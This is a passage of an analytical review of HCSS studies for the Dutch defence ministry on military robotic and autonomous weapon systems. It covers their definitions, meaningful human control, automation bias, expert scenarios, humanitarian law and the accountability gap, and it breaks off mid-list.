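# Esther Chavannes and the HCSS studies on military AI and autonomy for the Dutch armed forces

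## What did the Dutch Ministry of Defence have studied, and what could robotic systems do for its army?

Robotic and autonomous systems (RAS) are military systems with a robotic element, an autonomous element or both. They include small reconnaissance drones, driverless supply vehicles and missile defences that react faster than a human operator can. Between 2019 and 2021 The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch research institute, examined how the Royal Netherlands Army could use these systems and under what conditions. Esther Chavannes worked on the project as a strategic analyst and co-wrote two HCSS studies, one on the ethics of RAS and one on the regulation of autonomous weapons.

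HCSS carried out the project for the Netherlands Ministry of Defence, which financed it. Over two years the institute published five papers and held six expert sessions, which drew more than 200 people. A sounding board met five times to steer the research and comment on drafts. Its members included people from the army, the Foreign Ministry, Delft University of Technology, the applied research organisation TNO, the defence company Thales and PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns for a ban on "killer robots".

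The project focused far more on how to adopt such systems than on whether to adopt them. When HCSS released the ethics study, it argued that an arms race in artificial intelligence (AI) and the spread of cheap, advanced systems compel countries to adopt RAS, and asked how they could stay competitive without violating ethical principles.

In January 2021 Rademaker, Arkhipov-Goyal and colleagues (2021), in *Robotic and Autonomous Systems in a Military Context*, brought the five papers together as the project's capstone report. Each chapter has its own authors:

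| Chapter | Subject | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Military uses | Bianca Torossian, Frank Bekkers, Tim Sweijs, Michel Roelen, Alen Hristov, Salma Atalla |
| 2 | Ethics | Esther Chavannes, Amit Arkhipov-Goyal |
| 3 | New norms and arms control | Hugo Klijn, Maaike Okano-Heijmans, Bianca Torossian |
| 4 | Cooperation with industry and other partners | Bianca Torossian, Frank Bekkers, Klaudia Klonowska |
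| 5 | Implementation up to 2045 | Patrick Bolder, Michel Rademaker, Bianca Torossian |

Chavannes's part of the capstone is therefore the second chapter. It first appeared in September 2019 in *Towards Responsible Autonomy*, where Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal (2019) took sole responsibility for its opinions and stated that publication did not imply endorsement by the ministry.

The regulation study, *Governing autonomous weapon systems* (Chavannes, Klonowska and Sweijs, 2021), is not one of the five papers and was funded separately. The money came through PROGRESS, a framework agreement under which the ministries of Foreign Affairs and Defence jointly commission research. Here too the authors disclaim any endorsement. The copyright notice is dated 2020, but the file's web address points to January 2021. The study draws on a workshop that about twenty experts attended in late 2019.

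### What counts as an autonomous weapon

RAS is a broad term that includes both supply robots and armed drones. The term autonomous weapon system (AWS) is narrower. Following the US Department of Defense, Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal define an AWS as a weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They expressly include weapons that a human supervisor can override.

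The capstone's opening chapter and summary use a different term, "lethal autonomous weapon system", and a different test. Such a weapon selects and engages targets that match predefined criteria, after humans decide to deploy it knowing that "an attack, once launched, cannot be stopped by human intervention". The Netherlands proposed this as its working definition in the United Nations talks on conventional weapons. The wording comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a joint report by two Dutch government advisory bodies, the council on international affairs (AIV) and a committee of specialists in public international law (CAVV).

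The second definition excludes existing weapons that can pick and engage targets by themselves while a person supervises and can intervene. The councils placed Goalkeeper, the rapid-fire gun that protects Dutch frigates against incoming missiles, and the Patriot air defence system in this middle category. Their definition does cover Harpy, an Israeli drone that flies a search pattern over an area and attacks enemy radars that match its programmed criteria, without anyone being able to call the attack off. The capstone's first and second chapters therefore use nearly the same name for two different sets of weapons.

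The councils conceded that these engagements are so short that a supervisor may be unable to prevent a wrong one and may only manage to switch the system off afterwards. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal add that intervention depends on the speed of the machine, what the operator can see and how long the system takes to respond. If the supervisor of a missile defence has two seconds, there is little practical difference between an attack that people can stop and one that they cannot. The Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, leaves it unclear in *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* whether the power to override an attack, or even the duty to approve each target, would amount to meaningful human control.

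### Meaningful human control in the 2015 advice

The official Dutch position is that all weapons, including autonomous ones, must remain under meaningful human control. The capstone lists at least three elements of such control: people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the goal, the weapon and the setting to keep the use of force lawful; and the weapon is designed and tested for realistic conditions and operated by trained people. The capstone adds that in many cases this description does not settle whether a weapon is under meaningful human control.

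The 2015 advice is more definite because it specifies where to look for human control. The councils, AIV and CAVV, distinguished a narrow loop, in which the weapon itself selects and engages a specific target, from a wider loop, which is the whole targeting process. In NATO, that process runs from the commander's objectives through the choice of targets and weapons to planning, carrying out and assessing the mission. The councils assessed human control over the wider loop. People decide what kind of object a weapon like Harpy may attack, in what area and for how long, so by the councils' standard human control can be meaningful even though no one approves the individual radar it attacks.

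In the councils' view, an operator who presses a button whenever it lights up, with no other information, is involved but has no meaningful control. If the real decision to use force comes at activation, the commander has to know at that moment how likely the sensors are to misread a signal and whether the software could produce false targets.

Campaigners for tighter rules wanted more. Article 36, the British organisation that did much to promote the concept, wanted human control over individual attacks. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control asked that commanders have full awareness of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly. The councils answered that people have used weapons without perfect, real-time knowledge of the target since the invention of the catapult. That is a fair answer to the demand for full awareness but a weaker one to Article 36, because a catapult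 does not select its target, and a weapon that searches for an hour may encounter surroundings the commander never saw. The councils partly allowed for this by treating uncertainty about a weapon's behaviour as less of a problem where only military targets are present than where civilians are too.

PAX, which later sat on the HCSS sounding board, rejected the approach in principle. In its response to the advice, it argued that the decision over life and death must not be left to a machine, even if such weapons could one day obey the laws of war, which it found hard to imagine. Refining the wider loop does not answer that objection, because it concerns who makes the final choice rather than how well the choice turns out.

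The councils had looked mainly at the next ten years and advised a review after five. The government requested that review in June 2020, in AIV's *Advisory request Autonomous weapon systems* (2020), citing rapid advances in robotics and AI and new insights from the international talks. By the time AIV and CAVV published *Autonomous weapon systems* (2021), the development and use of these weapons had grown significantly.

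### Four degrees of autonomy

Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal sort systems by how much of the OODA loop a person performs. The loop divides decision-making into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act.

Under **direct control**, an operator performs all four steps from a distance, as with the RQ-11 Raven, a miniature drone. In a **semi-autonomous** system, the operator performs part of the loop. The Hero-400EC is a loitering munition, a drone that can wait in the air before it strikes. A human has to identify the target in advance, and after launch the weapon guides itself. A **supervised autonomous** system can run the entire loop while a person watches and steps in if necessary. The two authors' example is Aegis, the American naval combat system, which can operate without human input once someone has started it. In a **fully autonomous** system, no human takes part in the operation, although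 most advanced militaries want a person at least to start it and shut it down. The existing example they cite is software rather than a robot, namely learning programs that defend computer networks against new malicious software. Fully autonomous drone swarms were still in development.

Aegis is a supervised system, so it counts as an AWS in the ethics study but falls outside the capstone's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The two studies also differ on the network defender. The ethics study counts it as RAS because it has an autonomous element, but the capstone's first chapter excludes pure software because it has no physical part.

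That chapter also uses a different scale, which Torossian and her co-authors adapted from the engineering standard for self-driving cars. Its six levels run from remote control to full automation, depending on who carries out the core task, who monitors the surroundings and who takes over when something unexpected happens. At level three the machine does the first two and the operator takes over if needed; from level four on, the machine does all three. Torossian and her co-authors note that the top two levels could be divided further by whether there is an override switch. So although this scale describes the machine in the most detail, it does not by itself show whether there is such a switch, which the Dutch definition depends on.

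### How many of these systems are weapons?

Most of the public debate is about weapons, and Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal wanted to show that weapons are a small part of the field. They wrote that 30% of the roughly 500 known systems in operation worldwide were for the use of force, and that 45% of those, or about 14% of all systems, were for offensive use.

The percentages are based on the data behind the capstone's first chapter, for which Torossian and colleagues collected 299 distinct systems, mostly from a dataset of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They labelled 224 of them for information and intelligence, 126 for service and support, 85 for defensive force and 69 for offensive force. These numbers add up to 504 because one system can have several labels. The "500 systems" therefore appear to be labels rather than distinct systems, and a drone used for both surveillance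 and strikes counts at least twice. A factsheet in the same capstone gives another share, 9.5%, which matches a count of the finer subcategories.

| Unit of count | Offensive | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in the subcategories (factsheet) | 71 | 749 | 9.5% |
| Labels in the four main categories (2019 study) | 69 | 504 | 14% |
| Distinct systems | 69 | 299 | 23% |

The last row shows how many systems have an offensive use, and it gives nearly one in four instead of one in seven. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal warned in a footnote that systems with several purposes could affect the figures. The dataset also includes systems still under development, so "in operation" is too strong, and it leaves out maritime systems. It counts types rather than individual machines, so a drone in service by the thousand counts as much as a prototype. Secrecy probably hides some weapons as well, as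 Torossian and colleagues point out. The general claim still holds, since three quarters of the 299 systems have an intelligence function and most have no offensive one, but the 14% figure is less precise than it looks.

### What the army could gain

The Dutch army had already begun with unarmed systems. In the summer of 2019 its 13th Brigade trained in Scotland with two THeMIS unmanned ground vehicles, which it used for logistic support. Torossian and her co-authors looked only at land operations, five to ten years ahead, and judged robotic and autonomous systems on effectiveness, efficiency, agility and legitimacy.

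The HCSS study's first argument for robotic systems is speed, since machines already react faster than people and so shorten the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). The second is mass. A swarm of small, coordinated machines can keep up pressure from many directions and overwhelm a defender who relies on fewer, larger weapons. Robots also extend an army's reach by putting sensors in more places and by carrying supplies, which delays the point at which fatigue and shortages end a mission. The American Crusher vehicle, one of the study's examples, carries more than 8,000 pounds across rough terrain. Robots can also take over dull, dirty and dangerous work, which keeps soldiers out of the line of fire, although soldiers have been known to risk their lives to save a robot. Costs should fall over twenty years as the technology spreads through civilian products, but smaller states and armed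 groups will then be able to afford the systems too.

Robotic systems also have two weaknesses. The first is that, in the short term, they are more likely than humans to fail over a small detail or an unforeseen change of mission, and they have not proved reliable across all military tasks. The authors suggest that a commander would choose a dependable human over a machine that does the job better only some of the time. The second is that an enemy can disable the machines by jamming or hacking their connection. Both weaknesses directly affect the promised gains. A swarm in particular depends on communication between its parts for its mass and much of its reach, and without a signal it can no longer concentrate its attack.

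Defenders of drone strikes say they are more precise than strikes by manned aircraft, but the chapter cites a 2016 analysis by Wolf and Zenko in which drone strikes were about thirty times more likely to cause a civilian death. Remote crews flew those drones, so the finding is evidence against the claim that unmanned strikes are more precise, but it doesn't show how autonomy would affect precision.

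Torossian and colleagues did not measure what the Dutch army would gain. They took their criteria from the literature, relying heavily on a British defence ministry paper, and much of their outlook from a workshop of 55 experts at an unmanned systems trade fair in Rotterdam in January 2019. They acknowledge that it is impossible to give general levels of performance, and that one can only compare a particular robot with the people who now do a particular job. Their examples also vary in quality. For instance, they present the X-47B, an American jet drone, as a system under development, but the headline of the article they cite for it reports that the US Navy wanted to throw it away.

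### The army of 2045

In the capstone's last chapter, Bolder, Rademaker and Torossian imagine Dutch troops in the northern Nile delta in 2045, after decades of rivalry between great powers. The troops are on a European Union mission against smuggling, human trafficking and data crimes. The Netherlands has too few soldiers and uses robots to make up for the shortage. A lieutenant colonel commands three "wolfpacks" with 75 troops and up to 300 robotic systems, a force with the capabilities of a 2020 battalion. One operator can handle a swarm of up to twenty. Companies own many of the robots and keep them running, while soldiers operate those that use force.

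The authors combine such systems into a "unit of the future" that only slightly resembles a present-day combat brigade. They treat the scenario as a plausible future to plan against and do not claim to know what the army should finally look like. Its numbers are also best read as illustrative. The ratio of six robots to a soldier fits only if one counts just the 50 troops in combat and support tasks, out of 75 in total. The unit's reach grows from 3 to 30 kilometres, which would mean a hundred times the area around a single point, but the commander's coverage is only "six times larger".

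A bigger difficulty is that the story depends on reliable communications. The commander receives constant updates from every sensor, and spare capacity moves between units automatically. According to the first chapter, an enemy is likely to jam these connections, and the enemy in the story has advanced technology and, apparently, Russian support. The lieutenant colonel also doesn't fully trust the machines and, after many years with them, still dislikes walking in front of them.

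### The technical forecast of 2019

Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal thought it unlikely that systems would match human intelligence in the coming decade, to about 2029. They recognised that progress was fast, citing the fall in the error rate of image recognition from 25% in 2011 to 3% in 2015, compared with 5% for people. The 2015 advice had similarly reported that experts, on average, expected human-level AI to take several decades.

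AI has advanced quickly since 2019, and some forecasters now expect it to match humans much sooner than forecast in either document.

The damage to the ethics study is limited. It used the forecast to turn attention from runaway robots to more ordinary problems that can arise without human-level AI, such as algorithms that nobody can follow and operators who trust a machine too readily. The 2015 advice depended more on its timetable. The councils thought that a weapon able to choose targets nobody had programmed into it would need a high level of AI and the ability to learn, and that such weapons were unlikely for several decades. They were confident that people would remain in the wider loop partly because of that estimate.

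## Where should people keep control of a military robot, and when did experts trust one?

Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal considered a kill switch too simple a way to keep a person in control of a military robot, because an operator who can stop a machine may still lack the time or information to know when to stop it. They also thought it a mistake to look only at the operator, because many people share control over a weapon. They therefore looked for human control in the stages of a system's life, its separate functions and the steps of its decision cycle.

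### The three-part framework

The life cycle begins with design, when the army decides what a system is for. Future operators should take part in the design so that the controls suit them. Private companies often do the manufacturing, and the army has to check their work and the factory settings. During testing, operators learn to predict how the system will respond. Once it is in service, somebody has to keep monitoring it, because even routine maintenance can change its behaviour. Debates about killer robots rarely cover decommissioning, but an army that sells an old system, whole or in parts, passes its risks on to the buyer.

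A drone can be studied as a set of sub-systems, each with its own degree of autonomy. The 2019 study's breakdown includes engine monitoring, the flight plan, collision avoidance, radar, image acquisition and the payload. Few people object to software that monitors the engine, but more object to software that controls an explosive payload. Software may also become obsolete before or after the hardware around it, and the remaining parts may then react differently or stop working.

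The study also grades autonomy by which of the four steps of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) a person still performs. Advanced armed forces expect the loop to shrink to fractions of a second, so Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal want these forces to settle the ethical rules before deployment and build those rules into the design.

Together, the three views let an army identify the sensitive parts, such as the payload and the "decide" step, and speed up the rest. The study calls this selective automation and recommends it to the Dutch army.

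### Selective automation in an armed drone

Suppose an armed drone is looking for a missile launcher. Software flies it, keeps it clear of other aircraft and points its cameras. Image recognition marks one vehicle in the video as a probable launcher. An officer looks at the marked image, decides whether to attack and, if so, releases the weapon. Under selective automation, the army can keep automating everything before the officer's decision, because Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal list movement and sensing among the functions that raise no major ethical concern, and their summary adds computer vision.

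That is hard to accept for sensing. The officer sees a labelled picture that software picked out of hours of video. If the software has mistaken a water tanker for a launcher, or passed over the frames with children in them, a human still makes the decision, but with wrong or incomplete information. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal partly concede this. They call sensory control undisputed, but write on the same page that nobody can confidently claim meaningful control at the "decide" step without understanding the sensor output behind it. Human control over design and testing is a further condition.

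This condition negates much of the recommendation. An army can automate engine control with little effect on the decision to fire, but not target recognition. It would be better to distinguish software that collects images from software that interprets them, although even where a camera points affects what the officer sees.

The framework also leaves open how much control is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft, come closer to a standard in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which sets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Tracing means that one can always trace the outcome back to at least one human involved in designing or operating the system. If the drone's software cannot detect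 the children beside the launcher, the system fails on tracking, even though an officer pressed the button.

### Why operators lose their grip on the system

People often cannot trace how a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, reached its answer. Ordinary software can also become too large to follow, and the F-35 fighter runs on 24 million lines of code. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal accept that no operator will understand such software in detail. They compare the operator to a driver who knows little about engines but knows what the warning lights mean, and they suggest flow diagrams of the main steps and software that explains individual classifications. But warning lights only cover faults that the designers foresaw, so none will turn on when a recognition program is wrong but reports high confidence.

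A system that keeps learning after delivery may stop behaving like the machine its operators trained with, and software updates can have the same effect. At an expert session that HCSS held in 2019, participants said that operators would need new training after each update, and one added that an update could accidentally alter other capabilities. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal left the army to work out whether every update should require retraining or only updates to certain components.

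That choice has become more pressing. Schwarz (2024), in *The (im)possibility of responsible military AI governance*, cites a suggestion that drones need updates every six to twelve weeks to remain effective, and thinks AI systems probably need them more often. An army at war probably couldn't repeat all its tests and training at that pace.

Failing to install an update can also be dangerous. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes a Patriot air defence computer that tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long. The study attributes this to a disconnect between the army's users and its software contractors, which supports the advice to involve operators at the design stage.

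Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal also worried about dependence on contractors. They want the army to know what a system does and not simply trust the supplier. They cite a civilian example, the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes that led authorities to ground the aircraft worldwide in 2019. Boeing had moved the engines and added an automated system to compensate. When that system wrongly registered that the nose was too high, it pushed the aircraft into a dive. The pilots, whose manual did not properly explain the change, could not override the system in time.

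The case works well as a warning about suppliers, even though the study had only preliminary findings to draw on. It is weaker as a warning about updates, because the system came with a new aircraft model rather than as a patch to one the pilots already flew. The pilots' problem was that they could not stop the system, not that they trusted it too much.

Schwarz adds that the suppliers are changing. Venture capital investors have put about $130 billion into military technology start-ups since 2021, and they expect faster contracts and a readiness to fail and try again. An army that wants slow, repeated testing will go against those expectations.

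### Too much trust, or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output and overlook evidence against it. Automation complacency is a related problem in which people stop watching a system closely because they assume it works. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal illustrate the bias with the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system misidentified the airliner as a fighter and the crew failed to question it. The Stanley Center gives a similar account.

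Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the opposite account in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They say Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its report. That would make it a case of algorithm aversion, meaning too little trust in a machine, and more suspicion of computers would not have helped the crew. The HCSS account is also internally weak, because it attributes the error to a wrongly selected setting. Because the facts are disputed, the Vincennes is a poor example of automation bias.

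The Patriot losses are better evidence, although the 2019 study gets them wrong. There were two incidents, both in 2003, but the study describes a single incident in 2004 in which a Patriot system shot down a British and an American jet over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Breaking Defense reports that two of eleven Patriot launches hit allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, and that the F-18 was lost after the army introduced measures to put humans firmly in control. The correction strengthens the argument, since the extra human control did not prevent a second loss.

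The crews also had a very hard task, because nearly everything in the sky was friendly. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites an official count of nine ballistic missile attacks in the first thirty days of the war, compared with 41,000 aircraft sorties. Patriot was nominally a supervised system, but John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked with it for 35 years, wrote that with a poorly trained crew such a system is "a de facto fully automated system".

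Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compared the army's use of Patriot with the navy's use of Aegis in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They concluded that organisations can use the same technology differently, and that their training, doctrine and procedures can build in automation bias or reduce it.

Kahn and colleagues also think training probably explains the results of their 2026 study. In May 2025 they gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadets then usually received advice, which was randomly right or wrong and labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from an earlier survey,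 all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

The cadets changed their answers roughly two-fifths less often than the public. The rates differ between the paper's text (6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public) and its summary tables (14% and 23%), but the relative difference is similar in both. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested, but this made little difference to the public.

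Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets have better calibrated trust in machines than the public. Some of the gap may be due to skill. In the practice rounds the cadets got 77% right and the public 52%, which is barely better than guessing between two options, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets' attention to testing is stronger evidence of good judgement. But they looked at the aircraft before receiving any advice. The officer with the drone gets the machine's label together with the picture, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well that officer would resist a wrong label.

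### Can people control such weapons at all?

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist and a reviewer of the HCSS ethics study, doubts that people can keep meaningful control of such weapons. In *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), she argues that people working with computers tend to fall back on quick, automatic thinking, which smooths over doubt and ignores missing evidence. The computer can only process what someone has turned into data, and it is far easier to label a chair than to label enmity. Operators also cannot challenge a calculation they cannot follow. Armed forces want autonomy largely because it is fast, and that speed takes away the time to intervene.

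Schwarz concedes that training and experience might overcome the habit of automatic thinking, but only if operators can form a working picture of how the system behaves. Schwarz doubts that meaningful human control gives anyone real moral agency over a decision to kill, though it may be a useful concept for lawmakers. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal drew on this post to criticize the kill switch, but still advised the army to keep experimenting.

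Jan Maarten Schraagen, who writes from the field of human factors, replies to this kind of doubt in *Bounded Autonomy*, the closing chapter of a book on military AI. He is answering another sceptic, Linda Eggert, and does not discuss Schwarz. His idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who held that human rationality is always bounded because people reason with a simplified model of the world. Schraagen argues that machines are autonomous only in the same limited way. He calls what a weapon does by itself after activation its "platform autonomy". People set the limits beforehand by deciding on the mission, the permitted targets and the constraints, which he rather confusingly calls "mission autonomy". Hundreds of people may take part, including designers, testers and commanders.

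This is close to the "wider loop" of the 2015 Dutch advice. It is a good answer to the problem of speed, because nobody needs to intervene within two seconds if people have already restricted a ship's gun to incoming missiles. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) similarly proposes replacing "control" with "command", to ease the tension between the benefits of autonomy and the reluctance to give up control.

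Eggert objects that people may program a weapon to attack enemy combatants, but the machine later picks a particular person, and it may not be clear why. Schraagen responds that such a weapon has not been properly tested and that commanders would not accept it. This reply relies almost entirely on testing, but according to the same chapter, test conditions may not match those of battle, surprise is always present, and commanders outside routine situations must decide with incomplete knowledge. So the reply is convincing for a gun that shoots at missiles but much less so for a weapon that searches for people in a town. It also depends on keeping strict limits on where, and against what, armed forces may use autonomous weapons, and the ICRC (2026) warns of a trend towards loosening those limits.

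### Four scenarios in The Hague

For the expert session on 13 June 2019, HCSS invited people from the defence ministry, the army, the research organisation TNO, universities, non-governmental organisations and companies, and divided them into four groups. Each group discussed the same four fictional scenarios. The study summarises the discussions but gives no vote counts, so its results are no more exact than phrases like "most participants". The summaries show which facts made experts hesitate, and why, but not how common a view is among experts in general. Because the scenarios differ in several respects at once, such as the target, the urgency and the maker of the system, we can't be certain which difference changed people's minds.

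In the most controversial scenario, a Russian major in Syria was hunting an Islamic State leader in uncharted caves. The major could send in soldiers or a small armed robot that would fire when it recognised the leader's face. Nobody could call the robot back, because radio did not work in the caves. Its recognition software was 99.95% accurate, but only in safe test conditions. An engineer from the manufacturer was pressing for the robot to be used in order to collect data. Some participants said "go for it" and others thought the system was bound to fail. Most were in between. They worried that the robot would not recognise a surrender or a human shield, but acknowledged that it was probably the most effective and least risky option. One group would accept civilian deaths for such an important target, but did not say how many.

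The experts saw the remaining 0.05% as a major problem. How serious it is depends on how many people the robot meets. If each non-target face has an independent 0.05% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match among *n* faces is 1 − 0.9995ⁿ, or about 1% for 20 faces, 5% for 100 and 39% for 1,000. The risk would be low in a nearly empty cave if the 0.05% rate held there. But the scenario gives no breakdown of errors into false matches and missed ones, and errors in a dark cave would probably not be independent, since the same bad light affects every face.

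In the second scenario, the Dutch air force wanted to test an autonomous armed drone with a live missile on the island of Vlieland. The target had a unique shape and pattern, and a successful test would clear the way for deployment. An export deal worth €2.5 billion and 1,500 jobs depended on it, and the United States wanted it done quickly. The groups wanted more testing, repeated after every software update, because one exercise under controlled conditions shows little about how the drone would perform in combat. If testing remained limited, they would restrict the drone to missions much like those it had already carried out.

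In the third scenario, all the groups refused to use a swarm of Danish ground robots with lethal lasers to guard a Dutch camp in the Central African Republic. The Dutch staff did not know what would make the robots fire. Some participants wanted Dutch troops to train with such a system for years first, while others would accept test reports and the rules of engagement from a trusted ally. Many preferred a semi-autonomous swarm working with soldiers. They might reconsider under severe time pressure or if the troops were exhausted, although the scenario already described them as exhausted.

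The last scenario was set in Narva, an Estonian city that the scenario places in Lithuania. NATO expected a Russian air attack on the city and had put unmanned anti-aircraft guns along the border and on rooftops. The guns would fire automatically at opposing aircraft that crossed the border, and NATO had warned the Russian high command and president of this. Nearly all participants agreed to using the system, and one group thought it would be unethical not to. Participants pointed to its defensive purpose and to the warning. Unlike the Danish swarm, it also had a trigger that everybody knew.

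Participants hardly discussed ethics, apart from the risk of shooting down a civilian aircraft, as the USS Vincennes had done, or of escalating the conflict by mistake. One group suggested marking an aircraft first and firing only if it ignored the warning. Participants often compared the guns with familiar defences such as Aegis, Israel's Iron Dome and Patriot. The comparison with Patriot should have made them more cautious, because Patriot had shot down two friendly aircraft in a crowded sky and, in the scenario, NATO's own drones were flying over Narva.

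## Can autonomous weapons be used lawfully, and who is responsible when they are not?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but an army that uses them in war must still obey international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how armies fight and protects people who are not fighting. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal discuss four of its principles: distinction, proportionality, military necessity and humanity. In 2019 they knew of no offensive autonomous weapon ready for deployment that could meet these obligations, so they found it fairly easy to conclude that armies should not yet deploy one.

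### Four principles of humanitarian law

Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objects, and sparing civilians, medical staff and soldiers who surrender. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. To decide whether someone is taking a direct part, lawyers ask how serious the harm is, whether the person's act causes it and whether the act is connected to one side in the conflict. A camera image rarely shows enough to answer those questions. For example, a man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or repairing a pipe. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal thought a weapon was unlikely to be able to identify lawful targets across many settings in the foreseeable future.

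But their verdict on offensive weapons is too broad. Harpy, the Israeli radar-hunting drone, looks offensive, yet the study mentions it as an automated defence and notes that it had caused little ethical concern. An air defence radar is much easier to tell from civilian objects than a fighter without a uniform is from civilians. Whether a weapon can meet the legal requirement of distinction therefore depends more on what it attacks, and where, than on whether the mission is offensive.

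Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The standard is what a reasonable commander would decide in good faith with the information available at the time. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal separate the "easy" problem of how to do the least harm from the "hard" problem of whether to use force at all.

Suppose a missile launcher stands next to a block of flats. Software might calculate that a smaller bomb would kill two residents instead of nine. According to the study, machines will become better than people at this kind of calculation, though the result still depends on an accurate count of the residents. It is harder to decide whether destroying the launcher is worth two lives. The answer depends on what the launcher threatens and on the aims of the whole mission, so the study leaves that decision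 to people. If a weapon searches for hours, its commander has to make the decision at launch, before anyone knows the circumstances of the attacks.

Military necessity also requires that the target be a valid military objective and that the army need the attack to gain a direct military advantage. The main concern in the study here is speed, because if a machine works faster than its supervisor can follow, its warnings may come to define what counts as an imminent threat. In the scenario with automatic anti-aircraft guns, for example, participants worried about shooting down a military jet that had only approached the border to test the defenders' reaction.

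The principle of humanity forbids unnecessary suffering. It also underlies the Martens Clause, which protects people where no treaty applies by appealing to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Some lawyers think the clause can prohibit a weapon, and some treat it only as a reminder that customary law applies. Others hold that it prohibits nothing in itself but can serve as an argument, alone or alongside others, that a weapon is illegal. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal don't choose between these readings, but they think the clause prevents governments from assuming that whatever no treaty forbids is allowed, and that it makes public debate relevant to the law. However, a government that wants a weapon can adopt the weakest reading of the clause.

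### Twenty deaths or ten

Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal illustrate the debate on human dignity with a hypothetical system that reduces civilian deaths in a conflict from twenty to ten. One side objects that a machine has killed ten people, when only humans should make life-and-death decisions. The other side replies that ten people are alive who would otherwise have died, and that refusing the weapon would be inhumane.

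Better data on accuracy cannot settle this, because the first side, which includes PAX, would object even to a weapon that never made a mistake. The example also assumes that deaths fall by half, and the study gives several reasons to doubt that. Governments may use force more readily when their own soldiers are safe. If each operation causes ten deaths instead of twenty, two operations cause as many deaths as one did before, and three cause ten more. An enemy could also deceive the machine. In one experiment an image classifier kept mistaking a turtle for a rifle, and a similar trick might cause an early warning system to trigger a counter-attack. After the fighting, robots cannot build the personal relationships with local people that Dutch peacekeeping relies on.

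On the other side, machines do not get tired or angry, and programmers can build a mission's rules of engagement into them. A defence may also deter an attack if the enemy knows it is automatic. Operators far from the battlefield have less stress and more time to think, although the study also cites the worry that distance makes killing easier. The extra time is mainly an argument for remote control, because autonomous weapons act too fast to leave operators that time. Most of the other benefits depend on a weapon that can obey IHL, which Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal thought was still a long way off.

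### When a machine kills unlawfully and nobody is guilty

An accountability gap arises when a system causes unlawful harm and no court or other authority can hold anyone responsible. Under criminal law, a war crime requires a person who acted "willfully", and a machine has no intentions. Criminal responsibility is fairly simple to assign if a programmer deliberately misconfigured the system or an operator was reckless. It is much harder to assign if hundreds of people designed, built, tested and operated the weapon and none of them meant any harm.

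Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal note that "willfully" includes recklessness, so the gap is narrower than the word "intent" suggests. A prosecutor might have a case against a commander who sends a poorly tested robot into a crowded town knowing that it cannot recognise civilians. Honest mistakes and ordinary carelessness remain outside criminal law.

Under command responsibility, commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes, but only if the subordinate intended the crime and the commander had the material ability to prevent or punish it. A robot cannot intend a crime, and punishing it would be pointless. The commander may also be unable to prevent the harm if the weapon acts within seconds. The threat of prosecution can also discourage supervisors from intervening, because one who overrides the machine and makes things worse has acted personally, while one who does nothing can blame a technical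 fault.

States can be responsible too, if the conduct is attributable to them and breaches an international obligation. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal find it unclear where this responsibility begins and ends during a system's life, especially when private companies do much of the work. That seems less of a problem for the attack itself than they suggest, because an army is an organ of the state no matter who wrote its software. A breach is harder to show, because IHL judges commanders on what they knew at the time. An attack that kills civilians through an unforeseeable fault may therefore not be unlawful. The study often treats accidents and violations as one problem, even though some accidents involve no violation.

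The study then considers three ways round the need for criminal intent:

- **Contract law.** A ministry can write humanitarian law into its contracts, as the Montreux Document recommends for private military companies. This could help it reach contractors that are otherwise outside its jurisdiction. But the contractor's duties end where the text ends, and a war crime becomes a breach of contract.
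- **Tort law.** This is the law of compensation for civil wrongs. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes "war torts", under which states would pay for the harm their weapons do even if nobody intended it. No international system exists for such claims, and the study finds one difficult to imagine. Manufacturers are hard to sue as well. In *Koohi v. United States*, one of the American rulings it cites, families of the USS Vincennes victims sued the government and the makers of Aegis, and lost against both.
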